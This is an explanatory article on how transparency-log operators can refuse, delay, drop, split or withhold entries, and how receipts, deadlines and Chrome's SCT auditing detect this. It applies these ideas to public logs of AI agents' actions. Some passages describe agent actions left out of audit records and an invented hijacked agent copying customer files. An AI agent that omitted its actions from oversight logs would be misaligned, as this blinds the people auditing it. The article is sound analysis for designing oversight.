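# How transparency log operators can omit or censor entries, and what detects it

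## What is a transparency log, and how can its operator leave an entry out?

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of entries. Its operator publishes short cryptographic proofs about the list, and anyone can use them to check that no old entry has changed or disappeared. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, the logging system for website certificates. Engineers have since used the same structure to log encryption keys and software packages. Several groups now want to use it to log the actions of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out steps such as sending an email or paying an invoice.

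The proofs cover what is on the list. A reader cannot learn from them whether the operator recorded everything that people sent in.

### The four roles

A website certificate is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular website. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, issue certificates, and a browser will normally accept one from any of them. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, someone can obtain a certificate for a bank's website and impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, aims to let the bank find the bad certificate in a public log and get it revoked. The system does not prevent the certificate from being issued. In at least one serious case, the logs exposed rogue certificates from the authority Symantec, which Treitz (2026) cites as a success in *Accountability in Certificate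 Transparency and Variants*.

The submitter sends an entry to the log. For certificates, the submitter is usually the issuing authority, although anyone may submit one. Authorities have a strong reason to submit certificates because the major browsers require signed receipts from at least two logs before accepting one.

The operator decides which submissions to accept, adds them to the log and signs statements about the log's current state. When a certificate log's operator accepts a submission, it returns a receipt, a signed promise to add the entry by a deadline.

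A monitor downloads the new entries and looks for ones that matter. The bank in the example could run a monitor that raises an alarm at any certificate bearing the bank's name, or pay a company to do so. An auditor checks whether the operator has put entries with receipts in the log and has only ever added to it. Laurie and colleagues expect monitors and browsers to do this auditing, so the auditor need not be a separate organisation. An organisation that submits certificates can also operate logs. Let's Encrypt states in *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* that it submits every certificate it issues and runs logs of its own.

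The same arrangement could be used for AI agents. For example, a wholesaler might let an agent order stock and pay suppliers, with a record of each payment kept in a public log. The wholesaler is the submitter, and another company is the log's operator. A supplier that wants to see payments made in its name runs a monitor. An insurer that collects receipts and checks the log for matching entries is an auditor.

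The wholesaler's log is hypothetical, but some proposals are similar. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) builds on SCITT, an internet standards group's general design for transparency logs. The company that deploys an agent would submit a signed record of every payment, trade, contract or access to regulated data. An independent "evidence custodian" would run the log, and regulators, insurers and business partners would consult it afterwards. Emirdag restricts who may read the records, so this log would be less public than the certificate logs. Two other works are less specific about the roles. *Right to History* (2026) applies the certificate logs' data structure to the actions an agent takes on an operating system, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends an append-only ledger of agents' transactions and decisions.

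### A log with four entries

The proofs use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. The operator combines the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has made four payments, E1 to E4, and all four are in the log.

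```
            R4
          /    \
         P      Q
        / \    / \
      L1  L2  L3  L4
      |   |   |   |
      E1  E2  E3  E4
```

Write H for the hash function and || for joining two pieces of data end to end. Under the rules that Laurie and colleagues set out, the operator computes the tree from the bottom up:

- L1 = H(0x00 || E1), and likewise L2, L3 and L4
- P = H(0x01 || L1 || L2)
- Q = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)
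- R4 = H(0x01 || P || Q)

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 mark whether a hash comes from an entry or from two other hashes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other. R4 is the root. The operator signs it together with the number of entries, four, and the current time, and this signed statement is the tree head. If the operator later altered E2, then L2, P and the root would all come out differently, and the new root would not match the tree head that readers had already saved. (Treitz found no browser or log using version 2 of the protocol. Version 1, which they do use, builds the tree in the same way.)

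A supplier who received payment E3 may want to check that it is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, here the two hashes L4 and P. The supplier computes L3 from its own copy of E3, joins L3 with L4 to get Q, then joins P with Q. If the result equals the R4 in the tree head, E3 is in the tree. The supplier learns nothing about the contents of the other payments. These proofs stay small as the log grows. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof size of about 30 hashes, under a kilobyte, for a log of a billion entries.

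A consistency proof shows that the log under one tree head extends the log under an earlier one. Suppose the supplier saved a tree head from when the log held three entries, with root R3 = H(0x01 || P || L3). To prove that the four-entry log extends that one, the operator sends L3, L4 and P. The supplier recomputes R3 from P and L3 and checks it against the saved tree head, then recomputes Q and R4 from all three hashes. Because the same P and L3 went into both roots, the first three payments are the same and in the same order, and E4 is the only addition.

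A monitor can check more thoroughly by downloading all four entries, computing the whole tree itself and comparing the root with R4. If they match, the monitor has exactly the list that the operator signed.

### The fifth entry

The agent now makes a fifth payment, E5, and sends it to the wrong account. The operator never adds it.

Every check above still succeeds because the root R4 depends only on E1 to E4. The inclusion proof for E3 and the consistency proof from three entries to four remain valid, and the monitor's full download still matches the tree head.

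The omission does not show up later either. Had the operator added E5, the new root would have been H(0x01 || R4 || L5). Instead, the operator puts a sixth payment, E6, in fifth place, which gives H(0x01 || R4 || L6). The consistency proof from four entries to five is then the single hash L6, and it verifies. The numbering has no gap because the operator assigns an entry's position only when adding it. (Emirdag proposes that submitters number their own records, which would change this.) If no further payment comes, the operator of a certificate log must still re-sign the old root with a new timestamp. Someone who sees only tree heads cannot tell a day on which the operator turned away every submission from a day without submissions.

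Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this point. The party under audit could hand over exactly the same records in two possible histories. In one, the records are complete. In the other, the party also took an action that broke the rules and left it out of the records. The signatures, hash chain and any independently held checkpoints of those records verify in both histories, so someone who reads only these records cannot soundly conclude that every action followed the rules. Zhao illustrates this with a constructed case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and verifies, but the mail gateway, a separate system that every external email must pass through, recorded four.

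In Zhao's proof, the party that runs the agent leaves the action out of its own records, so the omission happens before any log operator is involved. In the wholesaler's log, by contrast, the wholesaler submitted E5 and the operator did not add it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the evidence differs, because an operator cannot refuse or lose an action that nobody submitted. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. The system guarantees the integrity of the events that reach the recorder, not that all events reach it. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency, takes a similar view that once the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat at the logging stage is a party that tampers with "what makes it to the log in the first place".

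### Five forms of omission

Once a submitter has sent an entry, the operator can keep it from readers in five ways.

If an operator refuses a submission, no receipt exists. Many refusals are legitimate. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, which governs the logs that the Chrome browser recognises, lets operators reject expired or revoked certificates and forbids them to issue a receipt for anything they reject. Laurie and colleagues also let an operator temporarily reject acceptable submissions to protect itself against an attempt to overload it. An operator with a bad reason for refusing can therefore give one of these legitimate reasons instead, or not answer.

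Delay means the operator adds the entry late. Certificate logs typically allow up to 24 hours between receipt and inclusion, so an operator can wait that long without breaking a rule. A day could matter a great deal for a misdirected payment, since the money may be gone by then. If the operator misses the deadline, two signed statements can prove it. For example, if E5 appears in ninth place but a tree head signed after the deadline gives the log's size as eight, then E5 was not in the log when it should have been.

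A dropped entry is one that the operator issued a receipt for but never added to the log. An auditor can't get a short proof that an entry is missing, because the tree stores entries in order of arrival rather than alphabetically or by name. Showing that an entry is absent therefore takes a copy of the whole list.

In a split view, the operator keeps two versions of the log. It could show the supplier a tree with E5 in fifth place and the insurer one with E6 there instead. Both trees extend the same R4, so each reader's proofs verify and neither has reason to be suspicious.

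An operator can also include an entry in the log but withhold its contents. It adds E5 and signs a tree head that covers it, but refuses to give E5 to readers who ask. It can still give them the hash L5, which is all they need to check every proof. Readers then know that there is a fifth entry, but not what it contains. There can be lawful grounds for this, such as illegal material in an entry. On an internet standards mailing list, Wouters (2016), in *How to redact an entry*, asked how a reader could tell such a removal from a government forcing an operator to hide a rogue certificate. Phillip Hallam-Baker answered that a party with the actual data can still prove that it was in the log. That is correct, and it helps the supplier who kept a copy of E5, but not a monitor that has never seen the entry.

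| Form | Evidence it leaves | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing with the operator's signature; at most an error message or a request that got no answer | The submitter |
| Delay | Past the deadline: the receipt, a tree head signed after the deadline, and proof that the entry's position lies beyond that tree head's size. Before the deadline, or without a receipt: no proof of a breach | Anyone who kept both the receipt and the tree head |
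| Dropped entry | The receipt, plus a full copy of the log that matches a tree head signed after the deadline and lacks the entry | Anyone with the receipt, first of all the submitter; a monitor without it notices nothing |
| Split view | Two signed tree heads that no consistency proof can connect | Nobody, until readers with different versions compare them |
| Withheld contents | A valid tree head, and failed requests for an entry that it covers | Each reader who asked, as that reader's own unsigned record |

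The literature often uses "omission attack" only for a dropped entry. Treitz does so, and calls a split view a "partition attack". This usage can mislead, because a design described as detecting omission attacks may not address an operator's refusal to accept an entry.

In practice, the rows differ in whether the operator has signed statements that contradict its conduct. It has if it drops an entry, presents a split view or delays an entry past the deadline, and anyone can check those statements. If it refuses an entry or withholds contents, it is the operator's word against someone else's, and the operator can always blame a fault. That excuse may be true. Ryan Sleevi of Google's Chrome team wrote, in the 2016 thread *November 2015 Google 'pilot' and 'aviator' logged 3 certs with invalid signatures*, that a long outage can make an operator miss the inclusion deadline, and that intermittent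 outages can mask a split view.

Even signed evidence has to reach someone who can use it. Treitz modelled Certificate Transparency in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for attacks. Tamarin found one in which a corrupt authority issues a rogue certificate and a corrupt log operator hides the entry from an honest monitor, so the monitor cannot blame anyone. Treitz concludes that the system in its basic form holds authorities to account only if the log is honest. Laurie and colleagues had said nearly the same in the protocol document, writing that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party because its operator can show different views to different readers.

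### Who could gain from an omission

Hicks observes that the operator of a flawed system can benefit from transparency by revealing only favourable information, and borrows the term "editorial control" for this power to choose what the public sees. The following two cases are invented to illustrate incentives.

In the first case, an operator shields a paying client. A freight company pays a log operator a large annual fee to record what its purchasing agents do. One agent wires a deposit to a fraudster, and the company's insurer will read the log before renewing its policy. The company would prefer to have no record of the payment, and the operator wants to keep its client. Refusing to log the payment suits them both, because only the company has evidence of the refusal. Emirdag tries to rule this out by requiring a custodian "without financial or operational interest in the Agent's behaviour".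 A custodian that lives on fees from the companies it records would find that requirement hard to meet. Commercial operators already run a related kind of log. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, describes a production registry of AI agents with a transparency log built on a Merkle tree, though it records the agents' registrations and not their payments.

In the second case, the operator also deploys the agent. For example, a software company might run a public log of agents' actions and sell a customer-service agent that writes to it. If the agent sends one customer's medical details to another, the company's engineers can see the record arrive, and its lawyers can see how it would help a claimant. Because the company is both submitter and operator, it could omit the record without anyone outside ever having held a receipt for it. Emirdag calls the guarantees against tampering "void" if one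 entity holds both roles. Courtney and colleagues list a "Single Operator Risk" for their own registry of agents. They are concerned about the operator forging events, but it could leave events out just as easily.

Let's Encrypt is also in that position, as an authority with its own logs. This causes less alarm partly because browsers require receipts from two different operators, so no authority can rely on its own logs alone. Browsers also reject a certificate that lacks its receipts, so an authority that can't get them will complain or go to another log, whereas a company whose agent has blundered may be glad if a log refuses its entry.

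Operators also have reasons to behave honestly. Google reserves the right to remove a log from Chrome at any time and for any reason, and new certificates cannot rely on receipts from a log that browsers have dropped. Google can justify the effort of policing the logs because it has a direct interest in certificates that work. Hicks doubts that this generalises, because in most other settings the people who design a transparency system either do not run it or lack the incentive and resources to make it succeed.

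## What does a signed receipt with a deadline commit the operator to?

A promise receipt commits the operator to adding one exact entry to the log by a fixed time. In Certificate Transparency, the receipt is called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), and the time allowed is the maximum merge delay (MMD). *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) defined both in version 1 of the protocol, the version that logs and browsers use. Laurie and colleagues kept both in version 2 with small changes.

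### The fields of a receipt

Suppose the wholesaler's log uses the version 1 format. The wholesaler submits the record of payment E5, and at 09:00 on 1 March the operator accepts it and returns a receipt with these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | Fixes how to read the rest |
| Log identity | A hash of the log's public key | Identifies the key that verifies the signature |
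| Timestamp | 09:00 on 1 March, in milliseconds since 1970 | Starts the clock |
| Extensions | Empty | Leaves room for later additions |
| Signature | Covers the version, a label for "receipt", the timestamp, the type of entry, E5 itself and the extensions | Ties the operator to this entry at this time |

The label stops anyone from passing off a signature on a tree head as a signature on a receipt. (Version 2 replaces the key hash with a registered number for the log.)

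The receipt's signature covers E5, but the receipt does not contain E5, so anyone verifying it also needs an exact copy of the entry. The receipt also omits the deadline, which a reader calculates by adding the MMD to the timestamp. The MMD is one of the log's published parameters, and version 2 forbids the operator from changing it once the log is running. The receipt does not include the entry's position either, because the operator has not assigned one yet.

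The timestamp is also part of the entry in the tree. The leaf hash for E5 covers both the payment record and "09:00 on 1 March", so the receipt determines which leaf must appear. If the operator issues two receipts with different timestamps for the same record, it must add two entries.

Version 1 requires the operator to incorporate the entry within the MMD. Version 2 specifies that the operator must give the entry a position, compute the new root and sign it. The operator may add many entries before signing a new root. Neither version specifies how long the MMD should be. agwa.name's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) noted that the MMD was 24 hours for every log that Chrome then trusted, though it did not have to be.

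### Why the designers settled for a promise

It would have been safer for the log to add the certificate first and then hand over an inclusion proof. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* explains why Google did not do this. If a log signs one new tree a day, a certificate authority would wait an average of 12 hours and up to a day for the proof, whereas authorities issue certificates in seconds. A website whose certificate had just expired could have been offline for a day. Google also needed the authorities' cooperation to get the system adopted.

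An operator can sign its promise, the receipt, immediately. The certificate authority puts the receipt inside the certificate, the website installs the certificate as usual, and the browser checks the receipt without contacting the log.

The drawback is that the browser can verify only that an operator promised to publish the certificate. If a certificate authority colludes with the operators of enough logs, the browser will accept a certificate that never appears in public. Educated Guesswork calls these security properties "much weaker" than those of a system in which the browser checks that the certificate is in the log before accepting it.

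This reason for accepting a promise applies to only some logs of agents' actions. It applies if a bank will not release a payment until it sees a receipt, because then someone is waiting. If the wholesaler files the record after the money has gone, it can wait an hour for an inclusion proof with very little inconvenience.

### A missed deadline, hour by hour

Here is the wholesaler's log with an MMD of 24 hours:

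| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00, 1 March | The operator signs a tree head for four entries, with root R4 |
| 09:00, 1 March | The operator issues the receipt for E5 |
| 15:00, 1 March | The operator issues a receipt for E6 |
| 09:00, 2 March | The deadline for E5 passes |
| 10:00, 2 March | The operator signs a tree head for five entries, with root H(0x01 \|\| R4 \|\| L6) |

The operator has dropped E5 and put E6 in fifth place. To prove this, the insurer needs the record E5, the receipt, the 10:00 tree head, and all five entries that the tree head covers.

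Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, stated the test formally. Write P for the receipt, F for the tree head and E for the list of entries. The evidence convicts the operator if all of these hold:

1. The operator's signature on P is valid for E5 and the 09:00 timestamp.
2. The operator's signature on F is valid.
3. E has as many entries as F states, and hashing E gives the root in F.
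4. E5 is not in E.
5. P's timestamp + MMD ≤ F's timestamp.

In the example, the last line is 09:00 on 2 March ≤ 10:00 on 2 March, which is true. A tree head signed at 08:30 that day would fail this test because the operator would still have had half an hour before the deadline.

The third condition protects the operator. Without it, the insurer could delete E5 from an honest list and complain that it was missing. The condition requires the shortened list to produce the same root as the real one, which would require two different inputs with the same hash.

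Dowling and colleagues proved that nobody can frame an honest operator in this way. An honest operator includes every promised entry by its deadline, so every later tree head covers that entry. An accuser could meet all five conditions only by forging one of the operator's signatures or finding two lists with the same root. The proof assumes that only the operator can sign with its key and that the operator's clock is right. A thief with the key could issue receipts without the operator's knowledge, and the evidence would look the same.

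They also write that an operator can still choose to omit a promised entry, and that "no amount of cryptography can prevent it from doing so". The receipt only makes the omission provable afterwards.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

E5 could be anywhere in a log kept in order of arrival, so no short proof can show that it is missing. *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for reforming website certificates, also notes this.

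In a log of a billion entries, an inclusion proof is under a kilobyte, while the leaf hashes total 32 gigabytes. The hashes would be enough for the insurer to search for E5, since it can compute the leaf hash E5 should have. The entries themselves take up far more space. According to Aas's *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, each six-month portion of Let's Encrypt's older logs took up between 7 and 10 terabytes.

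The insurer can shorten the search if it has kept an earlier tree head. The protocol requires a tree head's timestamp to be at least as late as the newest receipt timestamp in its tree. E5 is timestamped 09:00, so under that rule it cannot be among the four entries under the 08:00 tree head. The insurer then needs to examine only the entries added since, along with a consistency proof that they extend the old tree to the new one. In the example that is only E6, but in a busy certificate log it is still more than a day's worth of certificates.

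Some logs avoid the problem by arranging entries by key instead of arrival. CONIKS, a design for logging the encryption keys of people who use messaging services, is the usual example. The user's identity determines where the entry goes. Reading the bits of an index derived from it, a 0 means go left and a 1 means go right. Here is a tiny tree of this kind with room for four entries:

```
              root
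            /      \
          A          B
         / \        / \
       00   01    10    11
       |    |     |     |
     Ann   Bob  empty  Cat
```

Suppose Dan's index is 10, the only place where an entry for him could be. The operator shows the standard value for an empty place, the hash at 11 and the hash A. Anyone can combine these into the root and see that nothing is stored for Dan. A real tree has vastly more places, but almost all are empty. The operator can use placeholder values for whole empty branches, as Dowling and colleagues explain, so the proof remains short. *Proofs of Zero Knowledge* describes another method, in which the entries are sorted and the proof consists of two neighbours with nothing between them.

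If the wholesaler's log arranged payments by payment number, the insurer could use one short proof that E5's place was empty instead of the full list. The insurer would still need to get that proof from someone with a copy of the tree. CONIKS does not publish its full list of entries, to protect privacy, so only the operator can produce the proof, and an operator that has dropped an entry does not want to reveal the omission.

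Hicks points out that arranging entries by key allows short proofs that an entry is absent but requires long proofs that the log is append-only, while arranging them by arrival order does the reverse. In CONIKS, a user whose key was in yesterday's tree needs a new proof to know that it is in today's. Some designs therefore keep both kinds of tree and record every root of the key-ordered tree in the chronological one. According to Hicks, users must then work together to check that the two trees hold the same data.

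### Why a failed query is weaker evidence

The insurer might skip the download and ask the operator for an inclusion proof for E5. The server might return the version 2 error code "hashUnknown", meaning that it has no such leaf. Laurie and colleagues list two innocent causes: the entry may be waiting for the operator to add it, or the server that answered may be out of step with the operator's other machines. After the deadline, only the second would be innocent.

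The error also carries no signature from the operator, so a regulator has only the insurer's word that it is genuine. The operator cannot disown its signatures on the receipt and the tree head. Those two do not contradict each other on their own, because the tree head contains only a size and a root. The list of entries is needed to show the contradiction, which is that E5 did not go into that root. Once the insurer has all the evidence, a regulator can repeat the five checks without trusting the insurer or contacting the operator.

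A failed query still tells the insurer which entry to investigate. But the operator can keep the insurer from completing the set by refusing to provide entries or by not signing tree heads after the deadline. The protocol forbids both. An operator must supply on request a tree head no older than the MMD, and Laurie and colleagues tell monitors to treat entries that stay unavailable for long as misbehaviour. The evidence for either breach is again a request that was not properly answered. However, an operator that stops responding to hide one entry will usually alarm all its other readers too.

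### What the promise leaves open

An operator can keep every promise and still hide an entry for almost twice the MMD. Joyce (2018) demonstrated this with clock times in *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion on Chrome's policy mailing list, and the same schedule can be applied to E5. At 08:58 on 2 March, the operator signs a tree head without E5. At 08:59, one minute before the deadline, it signs another that includes E5 but keeps it private. It keeps showing readers the first tree head, which is acceptable because it is less than 24 hours old, until 08:58 on 3 March. Then it publishes the second. E5 has been hidden for 47 hours and 58 minutes, although all the timestamps comply with the MMD.

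Joyce argued that the operator should have to publish the tree head within the MMD, not just sign it. Otherwise an operator coming back from an outage could sign a tree head and put an earlier time on it. Ryan Hurst replied that the log's internal state and its availability should be measured separately, though he also found a delay of almost 48 hours unacceptable. Andrew Ayer sided with Joyce, because nobody can verify that an entry is in the log until the tree head is public. Version 2, published three years later, accepts the longer period, up to a maximum of twice the MMD. Backdating is limited because each tree head must carry a later time than the one before. A reader who already has a tree head from 09:30 on 2 March that doesn't include E5 can prove the breach, whatever the operator signs next.

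The operator also chooses the timestamp on the receipt. If it receives E5 at 09:00 and writes 11:00, it gains two more hours to meet the deadline. Version 1 requires browsers to reject a receipt dated in the future, but this one passes that check from 11:00 onward, and only the wholesaler knows when it submitted the record.

An operator can also backdate a receipt. With a 24-hour MMD, it could accept a new record at 08:00 on 2 March, stamp it 09:00 on 1 March, and add it to the log at 08:30, still within the deadline. The entry would not look out of place because the protocol does not require entries to be in strict time order. If the operator is dishonest, then, a timestamp is reliable only to within about a day. A company whose agent caused an accident overnight could, with the operator's help, log a warning that seems to predate the accident.

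Fresh timestamps can also defeat a reader who plans to check for inclusion. Educated Guesswork describes how a dishonest authority and two dishonest logs can make a forged certificate always look recent. The browser cannot yet expect to find the certificate in the logs, so it accepts the connection. It may discover the fraud after the impersonation has succeeded.

A receipt is useful only if somebody keeps it. In Certificate Transparency, the receipt usually travels inside the certificate and reaches every browser that visits the site, though it may go unchecked. Only the wholesaler gets the receipt for E5. If the wholesaler wants to hide the payment, it can delete the receipt, and the operator can then drop the entry without any outsider having proof. The supplier or the insurer would have a case only if the wholesaler had sent them both the receipt and the record at the time of payment.

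### What a day could be worth

For certificates, a day's delay does some harm, but not much. Dowling and colleagues recount that in 2011 an intruder obtained a certificate for google.com from the Dutch authority DigiNotar and may have used it for weeks before anyone noticed. In 2015, with logs in operation, Google employees took no more than three days to find two newly issued certificates that Google had not requested. Another day would have delayed that discovery, but it would still have been much faster than in the DigiNotar case.

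An agent can do all its damage in less than a day. The following two cases are invented, and both assume a 24-hour MMD.

In one example, a pension fund's agent starts a two-day purchase of 500,000 shares in a company. It sends a record of its first purchase to the log at 09:00. The operator can read the record immediately but does not have to show it to anyone else until the next morning. The operator buys 50,000 shares at $20.00, waits for the agent's purchases to push the price to $20.40, and sells for a profit of $20,000. Trading on this information may well be illegal, but the operator has not broken any rule of the log.

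In the second case, an attacker takes control of a customer-service agent at 09:00 and uses it to copy 2,000 customer files a minute. The agent's first record reaches the log's operator immediately. If the operator publishes it at once and a monitor stops the agent ten minutes later, the attacker gets 20,000 files. If the operator takes the full 24 hours to publish it and the company has no other alarm, the attacker gets about 2.9 million. On Joyce's schedule, the attacker gets almost 5.8 million.

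A log for agents could set a much shorter MMD, since the protocol allows any length. An MMD of five minutes would remove most of the advantage in both cases. But it would also give an honest operator only five minutes to recover from a fault before breaking a promise. Aas reports that several important certificate logs have failed to meet even the 24-hour deadline.

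## Who checks the promises, and how likely is a broken one to be found?

A deadline protects people only if somebody notices when the operator misses it, and a monitor cannot detect that on its own. The supplier's monitor can download the wholesaler's whole log and confirm that it matches the tree head, but nothing in the log shows that the operator signed a receipt for E5. Someone with the receipt has to look for the matching entry, and the monitor never had the receipt.

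In Certificate Transparency, an attacker who impersonates a bank has to show the victim's browser a certificate with valid receipts. Those receipts are evidence against any log operator that dropped the entry, but the browser has no copy of the log to check them against, and monitors, which do have the log, don't see the receipts. SCT auditing compares the browser's receipts with the log.

### What browsers check

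Treitz and co-author Robert Künnemann read the documentation of five major browsers and tested the browsers. All five require certificates to have receipts. Firefox, Safari and Brave do not check whether the operators kept their promises, and the study found no information on this for Edge. Chrome audits only a small random sample.

How much Chrome sends to Google depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, Google's service that warns people about dangerous websites. Auditing began in 2021 with users who had chosen the "enhanced" setting and so already shared browsing data with Google. For them, it works like this:

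1. Chrome checks the certificate and the signatures on its receipts as usual. It considers an audit only if the certificate comes from a publicly trusted authority.
2. If Chrome has not recently seen these receipts, it draws a random number and selects the certificate with a probability of 1 in 10,000.
3. If it selects the certificate, it sends Google the certificate, the receipts and the name of the website.
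4. Google looks for the entry in its own copies of the logs and raises an alert if the entry should be there but is not.

DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to extend auditing to every Chrome user who had not turned Safe Browsing off. These users have not agreed to share their browsing history, so Chrome limits what it sends to Google. It picks one receipt from the selected certificate and stops if that receipt is on a list of 1,024 popular ones that Google has already supplied. Otherwise it computes the entry's expected leaf hash and sends Google only the first 20 bits. If the hash starts with 3fa9c, for example, Chrome sends "3fa9c" and Google returns the rest of every hash it knows with that beginning. Chrome looks for its own hash among them, and sends the certificate, the receipts and the website's name only if the hash is missing. The 20-bit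 figure comes from the source code of Chromium (2021), the open-source project on which Chrome is built.

| Browser and setting | Chance of an audit | What Google receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, enhanced Safe Browsing | 1 in 10,000 | Certificate, receipts and website name for each one selected |
| Chrome, default Safe Browsing | 1 in 10,000 | 20 bits of a hash; full details only if the entry seems to be missing, and at most three times per browser |
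| Chrome, Safe Browsing off | None | Nothing |
| Firefox, Safari, Brave | None | Nothing |

DeBlasio confirmed the three Chrome settings in October 2023 in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, a discussion started by Wang (2022). Chris Thompson, another Chrome engineer, gave the sampling rate and the limit of three reports in reply to Lehmkuhl (2024) in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. Google can change the rate remotely, but Thompson wrote in November 2024 that it had not. He expected most users to make few audits or none. A browser that encounters 300 different certificates in a year has about a 3% chance of auditing at least one of them.

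The user never notices an audit. Chrome loads the page without waiting for the result, so if the certificate is fake, the user may already have typed in a password. Google and the log operator handle a failed audit between themselves. In March 2025, for example, the Chrome team asked DigiCert to stop two logs from accepting new certificates because audits kept failing, according to the thread *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025).

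Auditing also allowed Google to drop Chrome's requirement for one receipt from a log run by Google and one from a log run by someone else. The change took effect on 15 April 2022, according to the security company Hardenize. Under the old rule, a certificate that Chrome accepted could be kept out of every log only if Google's own log broke a promise. Now any two operators that Chrome trusts could do this together, though the audits might expose them. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) acknowledged that the new arrangement still relies on Google, since the team that ran Google's logs also decides which receipts count as valid.

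### The chance of detection

Let p be the probability that a browser audits a certificate when it first sees it, and let n be the number of browsers that see it. One browser fails to audit it with probability 1 − p. If the browsers choose independently, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one audits it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With Chrome's rate of p = 1/10,000, this gives:

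| Browsers that see the certificate | Chance of at least one audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

With 10,000 browsers, there is one audit on average, but sometimes there are two or three, and 37% of the time there are none.

These figures are generous, because n should include only browsers that take part. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency*, put Chrome's share of users at 65%. If 10,000 people with a typical mix of browsers see the certificate, and every Chrome user has auditing on, the chance falls from 63% to 48%. Repeat visits hardly help. Chrome remembers that it decided not to audit a certificate, so a person who visits the same site every day does not get a new draw every day. (Restarting the browser clears this memory, according to Lehmkuhl's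 reading of the code.)

By this formula, auditing is much more likely to find accidents than targeted attacks. If a database fault loses 1,000 entries and 1,000 participating browsers see each certificate, there are a million draws, and at least one audit is practically certain. An attacker who uses one rogue certificate against 50 journalists has a 0.5% risk of triggering an audit. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl in a reply that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for spotting unintended misbehaviour. He thought the sampling rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude for it to be effective against targeted attacks.

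An attacker can also reduce the chance of being caught. Stark and Thompson point out that an attacker who watches people's network traffic for a while may be able to tell whose browsers send audit reports, and then attack only those whose browsers do not. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can also block the report. Thompson (2020), in *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports*, planned to have Chrome store failed reports and try again later, so that the attacker would have to control the connection for much longer. When DeBlasio published the design for default users, Tom Ritter objected that its shortened hashes would let an attacker keep generating receipts until one had the same shortened hash as a genuine entry, so that the lookup would find a match. DeBlasio replied that the hashes would probably become longer.

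### Receipts that only one or two parties hold

A popular website sends its receipts to millions of browsers, but the receipt for E5 goes only to the wholesaler and perhaps the insurer, if their contract requires it. If both received it and checked receipts at Chrome's sampling rate, the operator could drop E5 with a 99.98% chance that neither would check its receipt.

The remedy is to check every receipt. Chrome checks only a sample because it has an enormous number of users and wants to limit both the load on its servers and the data it collects. An insurer with a few thousand receipts a day has neither problem. Once the deadline has passed, it can compute the leaf hash for each receipt and look for that hash in a copy of the log. When every receipt is checked (p = 1), a single holder is enough to find a broken promise.

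Partial checking would leave the most important records poorly protected. Suppose the insurer audits 1% of its receipts. If the operator drops 300 entries, the insurer has a 95% chance of catching at least one, so it will soon notice a careless operator. But an operator that wants to hide one embarrassing payment needs to drop only one entry, and the insurer has a 1% chance of catching it.

The chance of detection also depends on who holds the receipt. If two holders check with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A wholesaler that wants the payment hidden will not check, so p₁ = 0 and detection depends entirely on the insurer, which can audit only the receipts that the wholesaler sends it.

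### Who has to be honest?

The detection formula assumes that the auditor does its job and reports what it finds. In a September 2026 study, Treitz and Künnemann asked what happens if certificate authorities, log operators and monitors can all be dishonest. They say no earlier analysis considered the corruption of all three.

They described the system as a set of rules in Tamarin, which searches for sequences of steps that break a stated property, or proves that there are none. The attacker controls the network and can read, block, replay and invent messages. It can also take over authorities, operators and monitors and use their signing keys. It cannot forge a signature without the key, and it cannot forge a Merkle proof for a false statement. A corrupt operator can keep any number of versions of its log and choose which one to show to whom.

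The study tests two main properties. Authenticity means that when a browser accepts a certificate, the authority has checked that the key belongs to the website. Transparency means that anyone who later looks in the log for a certificate the browser has accepted will find it. Certificate Transparency guarantees neither if the parties are dishonest, and it was never meant to prevent every violation. Treitz and Künnemann therefore ask whether the system is accountable, meaning that after a violation it can be used to identify the parties who caused it. They require every violation to produce a verdict that includes everyone whose departure from the rules caused it, and nobody else.

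| System | Who must be honest to name the authority behind a rogue certificate | Can an honest monitor name an operator that hides an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the log operators | No |
| With SCT auditing | The monitor that does the auditing | Yes |
| With gossip about tree heads | The monitor and the log operators | Yes |
| With SCT auditing and monitor receipts | None of the three, if the website's owner obtains the monitor's receipt | Yes |

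Plain Certificate Transparency fails because a corrupt operator can hide an entry, and an honest monitor then has nobody to blame. If the operators are honest, the entry becomes visible, but only after the merge delay.

With SCT auditing, a browser sends the certificate and its receipts directly to the monitor. The monitor can identify the authority from its signature on the certificate and the operator from its signature on the receipt, so it can blame both even if they worked together. This holds only for certificates that a browser submits, so the guarantee is subject to the probabilities above.

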